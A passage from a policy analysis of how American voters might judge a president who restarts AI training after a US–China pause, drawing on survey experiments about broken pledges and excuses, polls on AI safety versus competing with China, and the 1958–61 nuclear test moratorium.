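The policy effect would probably differ most. Levy and colleagues' respondents were almost evenly divided over a war between two unnamed countries, and the estimated effect of +2 points is too small to distinguish from zero. Many voters already have views on the speed of AI development and the rules for it. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that they would like a restart with mandatory safety standards and dislike one without rules. The effect could therefore be well above or well below 2 points, depending on the terms of the restart.

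The table combines the three invented publics from earlier with three possible penalties: the 12 points Levy and colleagues found without an explanation, the 2 points they found with new information, and no penalty, as in the 2021 repeat. Each figure in the table is the change in approval when the president restarts AI development.

| Invented public | Policy effect | 12-point penalty | 2-point penalty | No penalty |
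|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen to restart | +12 | 0 | +10 | +12 |
| Mildly in favour | +3 | −9 | +1 | +3 |
| Opposed | −6 | −18 | −8 | −6 |

If the public opposes the restart, the president loses support even if nobody cares about the promise. Whether a president gains or loses support when the public is mildly in favour depends on the size of the penalty for breaking the promise. A 12-point penalty would deter some presidents from restarting even for a substantial strategic gain, but a 2-point penalty would deter only those who were close to indifferent.

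The penalty could be larger for AI than in the war experiment, because a pause pledge would probably be more explicit. Voters would have less room to read "at this time" into a president's promise to halt training until independent inspectors have approved a safety test. Levy and colleagues would expect a bigger penalty for breaking such a promise, and Trager and Vavreck found a bigger penalty for abandoning more specific threats. The president in the war experiment also had an obvious reason to reconsider, since the invasion was still going on. A president who left a working pause that China had not breached would have to find another reason.

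A president who halted an entire industry because its products were dangerous, then restarted it while the danger remained, might also look less competent, because at least one of those decisions would seem wrong. The loss of perceived competence could be larger than the small one Levy and colleagues found for leaders who broke a promise not to act.

Other differences would make the penalty smaller. Respondents in the experiment read about the promise and the reversal within minutes of each other, but a pause might last for years before a president ended it. Voters might also assume the president had seen secret intelligence about China, just as some of Levy and colleagues' respondents assumed there was new information about the war. That assumption would protect the president even if the intelligence didn't exist.

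A direct test would need four versions of the story. In two, the president halts training without promising how long the halt will last, then either maintains it or restarts training. In the other two, the president promises to maintain the halt until stated conditions are met, then either does so or restarts early. The difference in approval between the two presidents who made no promise would measure the effect of restarting itself. The difference between the two who restarted would measure the penalty for breaking the promise, provided that making the promise didn't itself change approval. To check for that, respondents could rate the president before learning how the halt ended.

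The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point penalty. That sample is almost three times as large as the one Levy and colleagues recruited, but slightly smaller than the one Blue Rose Research polled about AI in March 2026. Telling people about the pledge in one survey and about the restart in another several months later would also show how quickly the penalty fades.

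## Whether blaming the rival removes the penalty

A president who restarts AI training during a pause can say that China broke the agreement first. If voters believe the accusation, the inconsistency penalty should shrink or disappear, even if the accusation is false.

The closest evidence on whether blaming the rival works comes from experiments using stories about military threats, tariffs, prisoners of war and broken treaties. Researchers varied the leader's excuse or the other side's conduct.

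### Excuses for a broken commitment

In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz varied the reason a president gave for backing down, the president's party and whether that party controlled Congress. *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) reports that they used the same kind of invasion story as Tomz, and that people were about 22% more likely to disapprove of a president who made an empty threat than of one who stayed out from the start. Levendusky and Horowitz found that people often forgive a broken commitment they see as a prudent response to changed circumstances.

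In experiments like this, respondents have little reason to doubt the excuse. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, respondents who read the new information that reduced the penalty for backing in also read that military experts agreed with the president. Voters would hear an accusation against China alongside China's denial and perhaps doubts from the opposition. These results therefore suggest how much voters forgive when they believe an excuse, but not how many would believe it.

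Governments can also recover support with fairly poor excuses. Morse and Pratt (2022), in *Strategies of Contestation*, told 2,529 Americans about a future US government that had broken a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons. In the chemical weapons story, for example, it had failed to destroy a stockpile. A panel of experts had found the breach and published a report. The government then either said nothing or gave one of five responses:

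- It apologised and accepted full responsibility.
- It promised to follow the rules more closely in future.
- It fired a low-level official for ignoring US policy.
- It argued that protecting American interests came before international law.
- It said that the panel had no authority to judge the United States.

Morse and Pratt grouped these responses into three types. Each type made people more willing to vote for the government than silence did, but none fully repaired the damage. The government did best when a later review found that it had kept to the treaty, although Morse and Pratt warn that being cleared of an accusation may have won it extra support.

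Putting American interests first or attacking the panel made the government seem more loyal to its citizens, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but less law-abiding. An apology or a renewed commitment cut the share who expected further violations from over 60% to 45%. A president who restarted AI training could try to seem loyal and also reduce fears of further violations by blaming China and promising to halt again once China did.

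None of the five responses blamed another country. Blaming China might work better than any of them, because it doesn't require the president to admit a fault or dismiss the agreement.

### What people mind about a broken agreement

Blaming the rival can only remove a penalty that voters would otherwise impose, and Chaudoin (*Promises or Policies?*, 2014) found that many people hardly react to a broken agreement. He surveyed about 3,500 Americans through Mechanical Turk in 2012. The figures here come from the 2012 working paper.

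Respondents read about an American maker of metal brackets that was losing customers to a cheaper European producer. Everyone read that import restrictions would protect jobs at the company, and some also read one of three arguments against the restrictions. In the scenario, the president then imposed the restrictions.

| Argument against the restrictions | Approval of the president |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
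| They would cost jobs at construction companies | 67.5% |
| They would have unspecified bad consequences | 64.5% |
| They would break trade agreements, and Europe would sue | 58.0% |

Learning about the broken agreement lowered approval by about 11 points, close to the 12-point penalty that Levy and colleagues found for breaking a promise to stay out of a war. Approval fell by 14 points among people with no opinion on free trade, but only by 5 among its supporters and 6 among its opponents. Chaudoin concluded that people with firm views on a policy give much less attention to whether it breaks a promise.

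His data support that conclusion only weakly. Given the margins of error his figures imply, a 9-point gap between people with no opinion and supporters of free trade would arise by chance about one time in three. Among people with no opinion, the broken agreement did not lower approval significantly more than the argument about unspecified bad consequences did, so some of them may have been reacting to hearing any objection at all.

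A follow-up survey also supports the idea. Before reading the story, half of the respondents answered questions linking trade to unemployment. Among them, the broken agreement lowered approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 points in the other half. A president who spent weeks talking about the Chinese threat before restarting AI development might similarly get voters to think about the policy and give less weight to the promise.

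Chaudoin also tested why people object to breaking an agreement. About 500 respondents read either no objection or one of three: that the United States would be going back on its word, that Europe would retaliate, or that a court would rule against the United States. Each objection lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, a range too narrow to show which matters most.

Europe had done nothing wrong in this scenario. If China had already broken an AI pause, all three objections would be weaker. Americans may feel they owe less to a partner that cheats, and they have less to fear from retaliation when that partner has already stopped cooperating. A ruling against the United States would also be less likely.

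### When the other side breaks the rules

Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms?*, comes closest to testing the excuse "they broke it first". In his survey experiments, Americans' views on mistreating prisoners of war depended on how the enemy behaved, even though humanitarian law forbids a country to answer abuse with abuse.

The enemy's behaviour made the most difference among people who believed that the United States was legally committed to humane treatment. They seem to have seen the commitment as a bargain that both sides had to keep. Chu (2018), in *Essays on liberal norms, public opinion, and the law of war*, adds that knowing the law can make people more willing to endorse violations in return. A survey experiment by Chilton (2015) gave qualified support to the idea that democracies follow the laws of war when they expect the enemy to do the same.

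Some voters might therefore treat an unconditional AI pledge as if it had always depended on China. But people who believe that a law binds the United States may also differ from other people in other ways, so the belief itself may not cause the stronger reaction.

Chu also explains that earlier studies found no such effect because their comparison groups read nothing about the enemy's conduct and made their own assumptions about it. Voters who hear only that the president has restarted AI training may likewise assume that China gave the president a reason.

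A foreign government's breach can also change what people want their own government to do. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three survey experiments in China between 2019 and 2021, during the trade war with the United States. Reading about American protectionism made Chinese respondents more inclined to retaliate and less supportive of trade. Steinberg and Tan argue that support also falls for trade with countries that had done nothing wrong, which they call generalized reciprocity.

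If Americans reacted similarly to Chinese cheating, accusing China would raise the policy effect of a restart as well as reduce the inconsistency penalty. It might also turn voters against AI agreements with other countries, and a false accusation could do the same damage as a true one.

The comparison with prisoners and tariffs is limited because a more dangerous AI model could harm the country that builds it, whereas abusing prisoners mostly harms the enemy and people often think another country pays for tariffs. A voter who fears that AI will escape human control may forgive the president for breaking the promise but still oppose the restart.

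### How the wording of the pledge matters

A leader who restarts training after China cheats keeps a conditional pledge ("We will halt training for as long as China does") but breaks one that doesn't depend on what China does ("We will halt training until it is safe"). The table shows the inconsistency penalty to expect in each case, leaving aside the policy effect.

| What China did | Conditional pledge | Unconditional pledge |
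|---|---|---|
| Complied, and voters know it | Full penalty. *Evidence:* about 11 points for breaking a trade agreement | Full penalty. *Evidence:* 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out of a war, but none in a repeat |
| Cheated, and voters know it | No penalty. *Inference* from the wording | Reduced penalty. *Evidence* that people treat fixed rules as reciprocal; the size is *inference* |
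| Unclear | Partial penalty, depending on how many voters believe the accusation. *Inference* | Partial penalty, probably somewhat larger. *Inference* |

If China has complied and everyone knows it, the president has no excuse for resuming development, whether or not the pledge depended on China's compliance. The penalty might be larger if the pledge was conditional, because the president would also be letting down a partner that had kept its side of the bargain, but neither experiment tested that. The evidence comes from tariffs and war, so applying it to AI is a further inference.

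If China has plainly cheated, a president who made a conditional pledge can say the promise has ended on its own terms. Some voters might still complain, perhaps because they never knew about the condition or because they blame the president for trusting Beijing. The complaint about trust concerns the president's judgement and would apply even if the president had kept the promise.

A president who made an unconditional pledge breaks it as worded by resuming development. Chu's results and the experiments on new information both suggest that many voters would excuse this. But a president who had insisted that the pause was necessary whatever other countries did would find it harder to blame a rival, because opponents could replay the original speech.

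When the facts are unclear, the penalty depends on what voters believe. Suppose the full penalty is 12 points and 60% of voters believe the accusation that China cheated. Under a conditional pledge, only the other 40% object, so the president loses 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points. Under an unconditional pledge, if believers still impose half the usual penalty, the president loses another 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, for a total of 8.4. Making the pledge conditional would therefore save the president 3.6 points. Persuading every voter that China cheated would save the remaining 4.8.

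A vague condition could make the evidence almost irrelevant. World Trade Organization rules exempt measures taken for national security, and Donald Trump used that justification for steel and aluminium tariffs in his first term. An AI pledge that allowed a restart whenever "national security requires it" would let a president claim to have kept the promise without accusing China of anything specific. Voters might recognise this as an excuse, but they would have no clear test of whether the president had broken the promise.

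### Accusing a rival that has not cheated

For a reciprocal pledge to work, voters must punish the president for resuming development if China complies, but not if China cheats. In practice, the penalty may disappear whenever the president can persuade voters that China has cheated.

When President John F. Kennedy resumed nuclear tests in 1961, the Soviet Union had already openly resumed its own, so the public did not have to rely on his word. A rival's secret AI training run might leave no public evidence. The president may have only intelligence that cannot be published, and could also be sincerely wrong.

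Such accusations reduce the benefit of complying for China's leaders. Suppose the United States had a 70% chance of restarting if China cheated and a 10% chance if China complied. Complying would lower the chance of a restart by 60 percentage points. If a president could easily blame China without good evidence, the 10% chance might rise to 50%. Complying would then lower the chance by only 20 points, and China would have more reason to cheat before the accusation came.

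Some Americans already expect China to cheat on an AI agreement. In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, which argues against any arms control for AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write that China favours such agreements partly because "Beijing intends to cheat". They expect that American courts would make companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed them. They also think China wants to slow its rivals because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

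Their evidence is mostly historical, including China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. These cases give some reason for suspicion, but they can't show whether China would comply with a limit on AI training. Its compliance would depend on what it gained from the deal and how likely it was to be caught.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that meaningful verification is almost impossible, because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They disclose that the AI model Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing most of this argument. The argument applies better to how people use a model than to how companies train one. A pause on large training runs would restrict the use of chips, which Dodge and Hochberg call the most visible input and want Washington to control. They also describe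 how people get around such controls. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting to sellers where servers containing restricted chips would go.

If verification were impossible, a president would struggle to prove that China had cheated. That would matter little to voters who expected cheating and did not ask for proof. Julia Morse says of alleged breaches of international law that it "matters who wins the contest over public perceptions" (*How information disorder shapes global politics*, UC Santa Barbara, 2026).

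Whether a false accusation pays depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose the president has made a conditional pledge, and let *I* be the full inconsistency penalty. A president who restarts with no excuse loses *I*. One who falsely blames China loses only (1 − *a*)*I* if a share *a* of voters believe the accusation. If someone exposes the lie before the next election, the president loses the full *I* plus an extra amount *m* for lying. With a chance *e* of exposure, the false accusation costs less on average whenever

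*em* < *a*(1 − *e*)*I*

If the penalty is 12 points and 60% of voters believe a false accusation against the rival, a one-in-four chance of exposure would make the lie hurt the leader on average only if the extra punishment for lying exceeded 21.6 points. With an even chance of exposure, that threshold falls to 7.2 points. Inspectors could raise the chance of exposure, but nobody has measured how harshly voters would punish this particular lie.

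### Who could expose a false accusation

China would almost certainly deny the charge, and Americans might give the denial some weight. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, surveyed about 2,800 Americans on how their government should respond to an unnamed foreign country accused of invading its neighbour or imprisoning its opponents. Respondents were less certain of the country's guilt when it denied the charge than when it declined to comment. They were also less willing to punish it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

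Other respondents read that the foreign government admitted the act but blamed the circumstances. In the invasion story, it claimed to be defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Blaming the circumstances reduced respondents' wish to punish even more than denying the act did. This excuse is the closest match to a president restarting AI training and saying that China left no choice. Arguing that the rules were obsolete had no clear effect.

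Some respondents then read a reply from a panel of United Nations experts. When the panel contradicted a denial with physical evidence and eyewitness testimony, the denial no longer helped the accused government. When the panel rejected the excuse about circumstances, roughly two-thirds of the excuse's effect remained. Morse and Pratt found a similar pattern among 285 officials in the foreign and defence ministries of several countries.

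In the invasion story, the panel said that concerns about terrorism did not justify an invasion, but it did not dispute that there were terrorists. Inspectors who contradicted an American president would be disputing the factual claim that China had cheated. Morse and Pratt suggest that people may be easier to persuade about facts than about right and wrong, or may trust the UN more on facts. If so, inspectors could do better against a false accusation than the panel did against the excuse.

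The inspectors would also have a harder task in one respect, because they would need to show that something had not happened, while the UN panel had evidence of something that had. They could examine a named data centre and report that its chips had not been training a large model, but they could not rule out a hidden site. A president who gave no location would therefore be much harder to contradict.

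The pledge could partly address this problem by requiring the accusing government to name a site and wait a fixed time for inspectors to visit, and by treating a refusal to let them in as a breach. Voters could then see that a president who restarted without taking these steps had broken the pledge, whatever China had done. But naming a site might reveal how American intelligence had found it, and China could use the waiting period to hide the evidence.

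An honest president would have reason to accept inspections. If China denied a real breach, inspectors could confirm it, much as the UN panel's replies cancelled the effect of the denials in Morse and Pratt's study. Voters might then distrust a president who refused an inspection. The president could call the inspectors biased, but Morse and Pratt found that reminding people of past criticism of the UN did not significantly weaken the effect of its replies. However, respondents read only one sentence of criticism, and a president could repeat the charge for months.

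The people in this experiment judged a foreign government, whereas American voters would be judging their own president. Many would start out loyal to the president's party or disliking it. Evers and colleagues found that even Democrats accepted Trump's claim that backing down was in America's interest, so an accusation might at first persuade people outside the president's party too.

Independent experts could check the parts of the accusation that leave public traces, such as chip shipments, electricity use or a sudden improvement in Chinese models. They could say little about claims based on secret intelligence. Experts at American AI companies would know the technology well, but voters might distrust them if their employers would profit from a restart. If independent experts publicly refused to endorse the accusation, fewer voters might believe it, and the leader would then still face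 some of the penalty.

The opposition party has the strongest motive to challenge the president, and some of its members in Congress could see classified evidence. But defending China's record could make the party look weak, and it could be badly embarrassed if the accusation turned out to be true. Its safest course would be to demand an inspection without saying whether China had cheated. Voters may still dismiss its doubts as partisan, so a sceptical senator from the president's own party could do more to discredit the accusation. *Strategies of Contestation* does not show how well such challenges work, because no opposition politician or outside group answered the government in its experiment. Morse and Pratt expect leaders to keep an advantage on foreign policy, particularly where secrecy lets them control what the public knows.

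China could also make it easier for the president to keep the pause. A president who has accused China may threaten to resume development unless China opens the suspected site, and could then lose support for not following through. *Untying Hands* (2022) reports experiments in which the public punished a leader less for backing down when the rival responded with reassurance, a counterthreat or an appeal to shared norms. If China let inspectors in and they found nothing, the president could withdraw the threat and present the visit as a success, without admitting that the accusation was wrong.

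## What voters choose when AI safety is set against losing to China

Voters who believe that China has cheated, and who forgive the president for breaking the promise, might still not want AI development to restart. The policy effect, *P*, will be positive if they mainly fear falling behind China and negative if they mainly fear AI. Several pollsters have asked people to weigh these fears against each other, and most found that people choose caution. Support for caution seems to be lowest when it means accepting that the United States may fall behind.

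In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a little under half said the same of competing with China, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Respondents could call both goals important, so the poll doesn't show which one they would give up.

### From an easy choice to a stated loss

The mildest version of the choice is between safety and innovation, with no mention of a rival country. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 76% said they prioritised safety most when it came to AI, and 12% said innovation. Safety led by 80% to 10% among Democrats and by 73% to 18% among Republicans. The result is little evidence of what people would sacrifice for safety, because choosing it didn't require them to give anything up.

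In a 2025 survey, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in technology, asked Americans to choose between keeping AI rules and developing AI faster. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

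Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not a rival. Elsewhere in the survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of adults must have wanted both the rules and the lead. Gallup did not ask them to choose between the two. Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% support for independent safety standards using a similar question, which allowed for slower development but named no competitor.

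*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports on a December 2025 Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters. About eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Majorities in every group favoured caution, though Republicans were more likely than Democrats to want to move quickly.

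Support for speed was about twice as high in the Fox News poll as in Gallup's survey, but that may have nothing to do with China. Almost everyone in the Fox News poll picked a side. If all of Gallup's unsure respondents had chosen speed, support for it in Gallup's survey would also have been 20%.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, asked 1,040 Americans to choose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone worried about China could easily have chosen it for that reason.

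The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters between 3 and 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead in AI to China, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them supported the rules than opposed them.

The firm had found majorities for stricter rules in every party in a March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters. It told those voters that stricter rules might make American companies less competitive globally. Republican support may have weakened since, or the mention of China in the later survey may have discouraged some Republicans.

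Respondents to the Politico Poll of September 2026 were the least willing to risk falling behind by slowing AI development. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether reducing that risk justified slowing down and potentially falling behind. Many, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized staying ahead of other countries, including China. If about half accepted a slowdown, at least 13% of respondents thought AI could destroy humanity but did not accept slowing down to reduce that risk.

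The table runs from the mildest trade-off to the harshest.

| Poll | Possible cost of caution | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | None | 76% safety, 12% innovation | Democrats 80% for safety, Republicans 73% |
| Gallup, 2025 | Slower development | 80% rules, 9% speed | Democrats 88% for rules, Republicans 79% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Implied: less chance of staying ahead of China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Majorities of both for care, Democrats more so |
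| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Perhaps not being first | 75% careful in each main party | None |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Perhaps ceding the lead to China | Majority for stricter rules | Republicans less supportive, but more for than against |
| Politico Poll, September 2026 | Perhaps falling behind | Split on slowing down | Trump voters give more weight to the lead |

### Why the answers differ

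Part of the explanation is how pollsters present the downside. Fox News gave each approach a benefit, so a voter could choose caution and assume the United States would stay ahead anyway. The Politico Poll attached a possible loss to slowing down. Loss aversion, one of the biases on Kahneman and Renshon's list, should lead even the same voters to give fewer cautious answers to the Politico question.

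The policies in these polls also differ. A company can train a large model while following strict rules. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and someone who told Change Research that they wanted stricter rules may have imagined tests before release, with American laboratories still competing. Slowing development is a bigger sacrifice than following such rules, and halting it is bigger still. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's executive director, told TIME that voters did not see "stopping AI development" as an option but also thought it risky to give the industry free rein.

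That fits the institute's later finding that voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban. A president could therefore restart AI training under strict rules and still give most of the cautious majorities in the table what they asked for. These polls are stronger evidence that voters oppose an unregulated race than that they want a pause to continue.

Faster AI development can also look popular when a survey question leaves out the dangers. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, showed people a statement by David Sacks without naming him. It argued that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win" by cutting red tape and building more AI infrastructure, and it mentioned neither China nor safety. More voters agreed (35%) than disagreed (21%), and about 44% took no side, although 71% of people in the survey expected AI to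 be a threat or a concern for society.

Smaller changes in wording also affect support. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models and highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions covered somewhat different policies, so wording does not explain the whole range. Even so, a ten-point gap between two pollsters is weak evidence that voters have changed their minds.

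Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on 13 September, shortly before Politico published its poll. This may also have affected the result, if some of his voters followed his lead. But general support for safety had not collapsed, since respondents to *Trump and AI* chose it by more than six to one in the same week. The polls' different questions explain the contrast between these two September results better than a sudden change in opinion does. The contrast with Change Research's April result is harder to interpret because both the date and the policy differ.

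A warning about losing the lead also implies that the United States is ahead, which few Republicans or Democrats believe. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in June 2026, 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, while 30% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats thought China was ahead. This may be one reason Democrats seem less worried about losing the lead, along with the lower importance they place on having it.

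Age has a less obvious effect. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Yet in the Fox News poll, Balara reports, older voters were more likely than younger ones to favour forging ahead with AI. Older Americans seem to worry more about AI in general but also care more about beating China. A president who blamed a restart on China might therefore win over some of the people most uneasy about the technology.

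### Bringing China into the question

In a survey from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat, 50% still preferred limits and 33% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. Asking the same people twice gives a better, though imperfect, estimate of the effect of mentioning China than comparing polls by different firms, which cannot isolate that effect.

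The lead for limits over speed fell from 47 points to 17, a large change from a few survey questions, but more people still favored limits. The drop may exaggerate the effect of reading about a threat, because people who are asked nearly the same question before and after can guess that the pollster expects them to reconsider.

In their first answers, 66% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats favoured limits. The parties differed more when comparing the two dangers, with 47% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats agreeing that Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Only 23% of the youngest adults agreed.

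An earlier experiment tested whether arguments about an arms race change opinions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, told all their American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

- A National Security Council official argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China.
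- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- An article with the same warning quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then considered two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include common safety standards.

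Respondents weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so a person's view on investment barely predicted their view on cooperation. Many people evidently saw no conflict between arming against China and working with it. A president who restarted training while calling for a new agreement might appeal to some of them.

The nationalist article made little difference. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with the investment statement by 27%. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but did not have that effect, which is a reason to treat the Musk result with caution.

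These findings seem to conflict with those of America's New Majority Project, where a reminder about China increased support for developing AI quickly. The results may differ because of what people had read beforehand. Even the comparison group in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment knew that the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons and surveillance, so the nationalist article told participants little that was new. The America's New Majority Project survey compared opinion before and after mentioning China.

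If that explanation is right, a president could gain support by bringing China into a debate that had been about safety, but would gain less by repeating the point. Voters in a country that had negotiated a pause with Beijing would already have heard a lot about China. The experiment asked about military AI and took place before most people had used a chatbot. No later experiment appears to have tested arguments about an AI race on voters who know today's systems.

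### Restraint alone and restraint together

In almost all of these questions, the United States limits its own AI development while other countries face no limits. A joint pause would put the United States at less of a disadvantage, because China would also stop. Voters might therefore support a pause that both countries observe, but still want to end it if China withdraws.

The nearest available comparison is opinion on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire on targets without human control. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a survey of 1,202 adults conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The programme gave respondents a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, all checked beforehand by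 experts from both sides.

Of those surveyed, 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning the development of such weapons and an international agency to enforce it. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats. Overall support was down from 81% in March 2024.

Respondents had considered the argument that constraints on the United States and its allies could give an upper hand to enemies who used the weapons. At least 60% found each argument against the treaty convincing, so at least 34% both found this one convincing and supported the treaty. More respondents, between 74% and 81%, found each argument in favour convincing, including the argument that the weapons were too likely to get out of control.

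People might be less willing to halt AI in general than to ban autonomous weapons, since few voters' jobs or investments depend on such weapons. The proposed ban also included an enforcement agency, while a president and the Chinese leadership might announce a pause before setting up inspections. The researchers did not ask what the United States should do if China refused to sign the treaty or broke it.

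Distrust of China could be a larger obstacle. In America's New Majority Project's survey, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. In the other poll, 74% also supported the weapons treaty. If both figures held in a single population, at least 48% of people would support that treaty while not trusting China to comply with an agreement on AI. They may think that inspectors would catch violations, or that a flawed agreement is better than none.

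Americans saw some chance of working with Beijing. Zhang and Dafoe asked respondents how likely the two countries were to be able to cooperate on five AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making AI systems share human values.

Most respondents in Gallup's survey wanted the United States to develop AI with allies. Vigers and Lall report that 42% wanted it to work with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a few of its closest allies, and 14% on its own. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 55% supported coordinating safety standards internationally and 26% opposed it. Allies can coordinate with one another and still race against China, so neither result shows support for a joint halt.

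The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll, as TIME described it, found that 50% of respondents wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted the United States to build such systems as fast as possible to outpace China. Some of the 50% may have liked their option because it kept the United States in charge, and they might not be satisfied with a pause in which American and Chinese laboratories stopped on equal terms.

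A simple comparison shows how a voter can support a joint pause and then favour a restart without changing their values. Let *B* be the benefit the voter sees in staying paused, *H* the harm they expect if the United States falls behind, and *k* the chance that staying paused will lead to that. The voter wants to keep the pause when

*B* > *kH*

Suppose *B* is 40 and *H* is 100. If inspectors are checking both countries and *k* is 20%, the voter compares 40 with 20% of 100, which is 20, and wants to stay paused. If China then openly starts a large training run, *k* might rise to 80%. The benefit, *B*, would fall, perhaps to 15, because a Chinese model could cause the accident that Americans had stopped training to avoid. The voter now compares 15 with 80 and wants to restart. A voter who puts *H* at only 10 would compare 15 with 8 and still want to keep the pause.

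Most of the polls in the table describe a *k* that is vague or low. "Potentially" falling behind could mean a small chance or a near certainty, so respondents have to guess the figure. Whether the policy effect after a breach is positive or negative depends on how many voters resemble the first example and how many the second. No pollster appears to have measured these shares by asking about a pause in 2026 both with and without China joining. Questions such as Verasight's, which found 67% in favour of a pause, don't mention any other country.

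### A restart after a known breach

There also appears to be no poll on how people would judge a president who restarted development after China was caught breaking a joint pause. Americans are already split over slowing down when the country might fall behind, so fewer would probably accept a complete halt when a rival was certainly racing ahead. A restart under compulsory safety standards would also suit the many voters who prefer standards to a ban. The policy effect of that restart is therefore likely to be positive if the breach is proven.

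Voters' reaction to a restart without rules is harder to predict. Even after thinking about the threat from China, half of the respondents to America's New Majority Project wanted to limit AI development at home, and a third wanted it to go as fast as possible. But they weren't asked to choose between speed and a complete halt that China had already abandoned. Some people who prefer limits would accept an unregulated restart over a continued pause, and others would want the president to cut off China's supply of chips instead.

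A pollster could test this by describing a joint pause and randomly telling people that inspectors had confirmed a Chinese breach, that the president had alleged a breach and China had denied it, or that China was complying. Respondents would then choose among keeping the pause, keeping it while imposing sanctions on China, restarting under mandatory standards, and restarting without such standards. Without the sanctions option, some would pick a restart just to respond to the breach. The pollster would also need to state how far behind the United States might fall if it waited, since people's guesses could vary widely.

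Even good answers to such a question might not hold through a real crisis. Discussing China within a single survey raised support for the fastest possible development by 14 points. Weeks of news about a confirmed breach could raise it further, while an accident at an American laboratory in the same weeks could lower it.

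## What happened to leaders who broke comparable pledges

In September 1961, President John F. Kennedy resumed American nuclear tests after a pause of almost three years, two weeks after the Soviet Union had resumed its own. This is the closest precedent for an AI restart blamed on China, because two rivals had publicly halted work on a dangerous technology, without inspectors, and then one of them resumed. Later American withdrawals from nuclear agreements are harder to compare, mainly because the presidents who withdrew had not made the original promises.

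### How the nuclear test moratorium ended

In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons for a year from 31 October, while it negotiated a permanent ban. Britain and the Soviet Union stopped too. The talks stalled over inspections, and Eisenhower let the American promise lapse at the end of 1959, saying that the United States was now free to test but would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. Kennedy campaigned for continuing the moratorium and kept to it when he took office.

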